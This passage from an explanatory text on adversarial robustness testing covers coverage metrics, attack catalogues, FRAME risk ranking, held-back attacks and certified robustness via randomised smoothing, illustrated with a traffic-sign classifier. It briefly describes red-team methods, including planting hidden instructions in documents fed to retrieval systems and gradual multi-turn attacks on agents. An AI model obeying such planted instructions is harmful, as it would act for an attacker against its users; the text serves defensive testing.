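Their broader objection is that coverage and the ability to find faults are different qualities. A test set of only successful attacks finds many faults but may leave most of the model's ordinary behaviour untested. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a set should score higher than ordinary test images, and that images altered without changing the model's answer should score lower. Kim and colleagues tested the second assumption on 101 networks with deliberately planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better,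 but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

NLC may therefore help guide a search, but it doesn't give an owner a percentage to report. ETSI suggests that testers stop when the model reaches a preset level of robustness, instead of relying on coverage.

### Coverage by catalogue

A tester can work through a catalogue of attacks without looking inside the model. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues organises attacks by the attacker's goal, so a tester can use it to check that no goal is missing from the tests. MITRE's ATLAS organises attacks by what the attacker does, so a tester can use it to check the steps an attacker might take to reach each goal.

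The percentage of a catalogue's entries that were tested is misleading, because it depends on which attacks the catalogue includes and how finely it divides them. Someone who ran every attack technique on ETSI's list could claim 100% coverage of it without testing for poisoning, model theft or membership inference. Splitting one entry into five would also change the percentage, even if the testing stayed the same.

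A tester can also tick an entry after a weak test. The tick looks the same whether they tried one backdoor trigger or a million, and some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient black-box test.

To address some of these problems, OWASP advises people testing agents to set minimum coverage before they start, including which layers of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The layers are the model's reasoning, the tools it uses, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents. Testers should then list every threat category they did not test, because OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings.

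OWASP applies the same rule to systems that search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's prompt. Such a system may take in documents from uploads, a shared drive, a wiki and a web crawler. If the tester planted hidden instructions only in uploaded files, the report should list the other three routes as untested.

Applied to the traffic-sign classifier, the rule might produce a table like this one, with invented results:

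| Attack | Goal | Access | Budget | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Any wrong label | Gradients | 3% of the range per colour value | 1,000 photographs | 46% succeeded |
| Evasion | "Speed limit 80" | Labels | Sticker on 5% of the sign | 200 stop signs | 8% succeeded |
| Evasion | Any other chosen label | – | – | Not tested | Unknown |
| Poisoning and backdoors | All | – | – | Not tested: supplier withheld the training data | Unknown |
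| Model theft | Copy of the classifier | – | – | Not tested: no time | Unknown |

The owner can use the untested rows to decide what to do next. They might ask the supplier for the training data, or conclude that a copied sign classifier would do little harm. Without those rows, a reader could easily mistake the 8% for the risk of any targeted attack. The table doesn't need an overall percentage, and with different rows it works equally well for a decision forest or an agent.

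### Ranking the cells by risk

A tester who can't fill the whole grid may prefer to start with the attacks most likely to do harm. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automatic way to rank them. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system, a particular attacker and the harm that different failures would cause. The owner needs to know the system but not the research on attacks.

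For each attack, FRAME multiplies together scores between 0 and 1 for the conditions the attack requires, such as the ability to alter training data, and rescales the product to get a feasibility score. It then multiplies this score by a success rate taken from published experiments on similar systems. If no experiment matches closely, it uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.

It does this separately for digital attacks, such as an altered image file, and physical ones, such as a sticker. Suppose the feasibility of an attack on the sign classifier is 0.8 digitally and 0.3 physically, and the published success rates are 60% and 40%. The likelihoods are 0.48 and 0.12, and the chance that at least one of the two works is

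$$1-(1-0.48)(1-0.12)\approx 0.54$$

FRAME then adjusts this for the harm that the attack would do and converts it to a score from 0 to 10.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems, including a malware detector for e-mail and a controller for satellite beams. One system ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the assumed attacker poses as a buyer. These were its five highest risks:

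| Attack on the review system | Score |
|---|---|
| Submit variations of a review and watch how high they appear | 5.984 |
| Prepare a review on a surrogate model | 5.593 |
| Find reviews that slow the system down by timing their appearance | 2.849 |
| Prepare such slow reviews on a surrogate model | 2.737 |
| Copy the model by watching the ranking | 2.682 |

A tester with time for only two tests would run the first two and report the other three as untested. Three specialists gave the rankings an average accuracy rating of 9 out of 10 across the six systems, and the owners agreed. These ratings are weaker support than they seem, because everyone saw FRAME's ranking before judging it and nobody attacked the systems to check the order.

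The success rates are another source of error. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, and only 4% of the records concern attacks on availability, so FRAME has less evidence on the slow reviews than on misclassification. Published rates can also depend heavily on the experimental setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that small changes to the setup made poisoning attacks fail.

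FRAME can update its scores after the owner adds a defence, but its formula lowers them too far. When adversarial training cuts the success rate of the top attack to 30%, FRAME multiplies the old score of 5.984 by 0.3 and gets 1.795, which puts the attack below the three attacks the defence doesn't affect. But the old score already included the old success rate, so if that rate was 60%, the defence has halved it and the score should be 2.992, still the highest on the list. An owner who relied on the updated ranking could stop testing for the greatest risk too early.

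### Attacks that the defence was not built for

A ranking based on published attacks doesn't measure a model's resistance to unpublished ones, but testers can get some idea of it by holding attacks back. The developer builds the defence against certain types of attack, and the tester then tries types not used in building it. The gap between the results for the two groups shows how much of the resistance carries over.

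There is little reason to expect protection against one attack to carry over fully to others, because different attacks use different kinds of change. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a Euclidean change of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. Turning one black pixel white makes a similar Euclidean change, about 1.73, but it changes each of that pixel's three colour values by 1, more than 30 times as much. A defence against faint changes across the whole image may therefore have no effect on the altered pixel.

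Rotating or shifting a picture is another suitable test. Moving a photograph by a single pixel can change the values along every edge by nearly their full range, though a person would see the same sign. ETSI points out that this attack has only three settings (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift). A tester can therefore try a whole grid of combinations. A grid of 61 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts takes 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 queries per photograph. The test needs only the classifier's output labels, so it works on any image classifier, and the same queries show which wrong labels these changes can produce.

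Suppose a classifier identifies 65% of signs correctly under the faint changes that its developer trained it to withstand, but only 30% after rotation and 20% with stickers, two attacks held back from training. The tester should report all three figures separately because they belong to different threat models. The classifier's accuracy on the held-back attacks before the developer added the defence would also be useful, since the defence may have raised or lowered it.

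*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* compares examples from gradient attacks with examples from methods designed to raise neuron coverage. Retraining a network on one kind of example did not repair the errors exposed by the other. A developer who retrained and then repeated only the original test would have seen an improvement and missed the remaining errors.

Tests of language models and agents have similar gaps. OWASP warns that an agent's resistance to single messages does not predict how it will behave in a long conversation, where an attacker can change a request a little at a time. It recommends testing the two separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in *On Task, Off Track* showed that resistance to one attacker's goal may not extend to another.

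The held-back attacks are unforeseen only by the developer, since the tester has to know them. They are no longer useful once the developer has seen the results and trained against those attacks, so the tester needs new ones for the next round.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer on a given input, so testers don't have to guess what attackers will try.

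A tester can use a model's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change, to prove that sufficiently small changes to an input cannot alter its label. If no score can change by more than *K* times the size of the change to the input, and the top score leads by *g*, no change smaller than *g* / (2*K*) can alter the label. For a simple network, a tester can calculate *K* by multiplying the constants of its layers. But five layers with a constant of 10 each give *K* = 100,000, so with a lead of 2, the proof covers only changes smaller than 0.00001. The calculation requires the network's weights, and the method doesn't work on a random forest, because its scores can jump after a tiny change to the input.

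Randomised smoothing works on any base classifier that accepts noisy inputs, because it needs only the labels the classifier returns. The owner makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The owner then runs the copies through the base classifier and returns the most common label. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the base classifier.

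Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top label, *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the values of Φ<sup>−1</sup> are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

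The proof works because a small change to the photograph barely changes the collection of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance δ, a label's probability can fall from *p* to no lower than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − δ/σ) and rise to no higher than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) + δ/σ). This holds for any base classifier.

For a targeted attack, the tester replaces the runner-up's probability with that of the target label. Suppose the classifier labels the noisy copies of a stop sign "speed limit 80" with probability 0.001. The certified distance against that label is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 3.09) = 1.09. The table shows how far each label's probability could move. Each entry is a separate worst case, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

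| Distance moved | "Stop", at least | Runner-up, at most | "Speed limit 80", at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.32 | 74% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 1.09 | 18% | 82% | 18% |

An attacker might be able to make the smoothed classifier output the runner-up, such as "yield", at distances beyond 0.64, but no attacker can make it output "speed limit 80" at distances up to 1.09. An owner who cares mainly about the "speed limit 80" error can therefore claim a larger safe distance without changing the model.

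A certificate covers every targeted and untargeted evasion attack up to the certified distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds whatever access the attacker has to the model, because the proof applies to every change to the input within that distance, however the attacker finds it.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified distance of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the share that would still be labeled correctly under every permitted change, while robust accuracy after a set of attacks is an upper bound. If certified accuracy on the photographs is 41% and attacks on the same smoothed classifier leave 62% correct, the true share is between 41% and 62%, apart from sampling error.

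The main drawback is the number of queries. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the tester has to estimate them from a sample. If the base classifier reads 920 of 1,000 noisy copies as "stop", the true probability is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified distance of 0.61 for σ = 0.5. The sample size also limits the distance. Even if every copy gets the same label, the tester can certify a distance of at most 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, at the same σ and confidence. Certifying 10,000 photographs with 100,000 copies each takes a billion queries. The certificate does not cover the base classifier, so the owner also has to use the smoothed classifier in practice, which needs many queries for every answer.

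Noise also makes inputs harder to classify. A standard deviation of 0.5 is half the full range of a colour value, and an ordinary network would misclassify many pictures with that much noise, so the owner usually has to train the base classifier on noisy pictures. More noise can reduce the certified distance. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the top label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance falls from 0.64 to 0.25.

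Adding normally distributed noise makes sense for pixel values, but a loan application has an income in thousands, an age in years and perhaps a job title. The owner would have to put the numbers on a common scale and find another method for the job title. The noise also can't be added directly to the words of an e-mail.

The certified distances are small for large images. If an attacker changes all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph equally, a Euclidean distance of 0.64 allows each value to change by only about 0.0016, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker or a slight rotation easily exceeds the limit.

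A certificate proves that the answer stays the same, but the answer can still be wrong. If poisoned training data has taught the classifier to read a certain stop sign as "speed limit 80", the owner may get a valid certificate for that wrong answer. An attacker can also copy the model or work out whose records it learned from without changing its answers, so certificates don't cover those parts of the grid.
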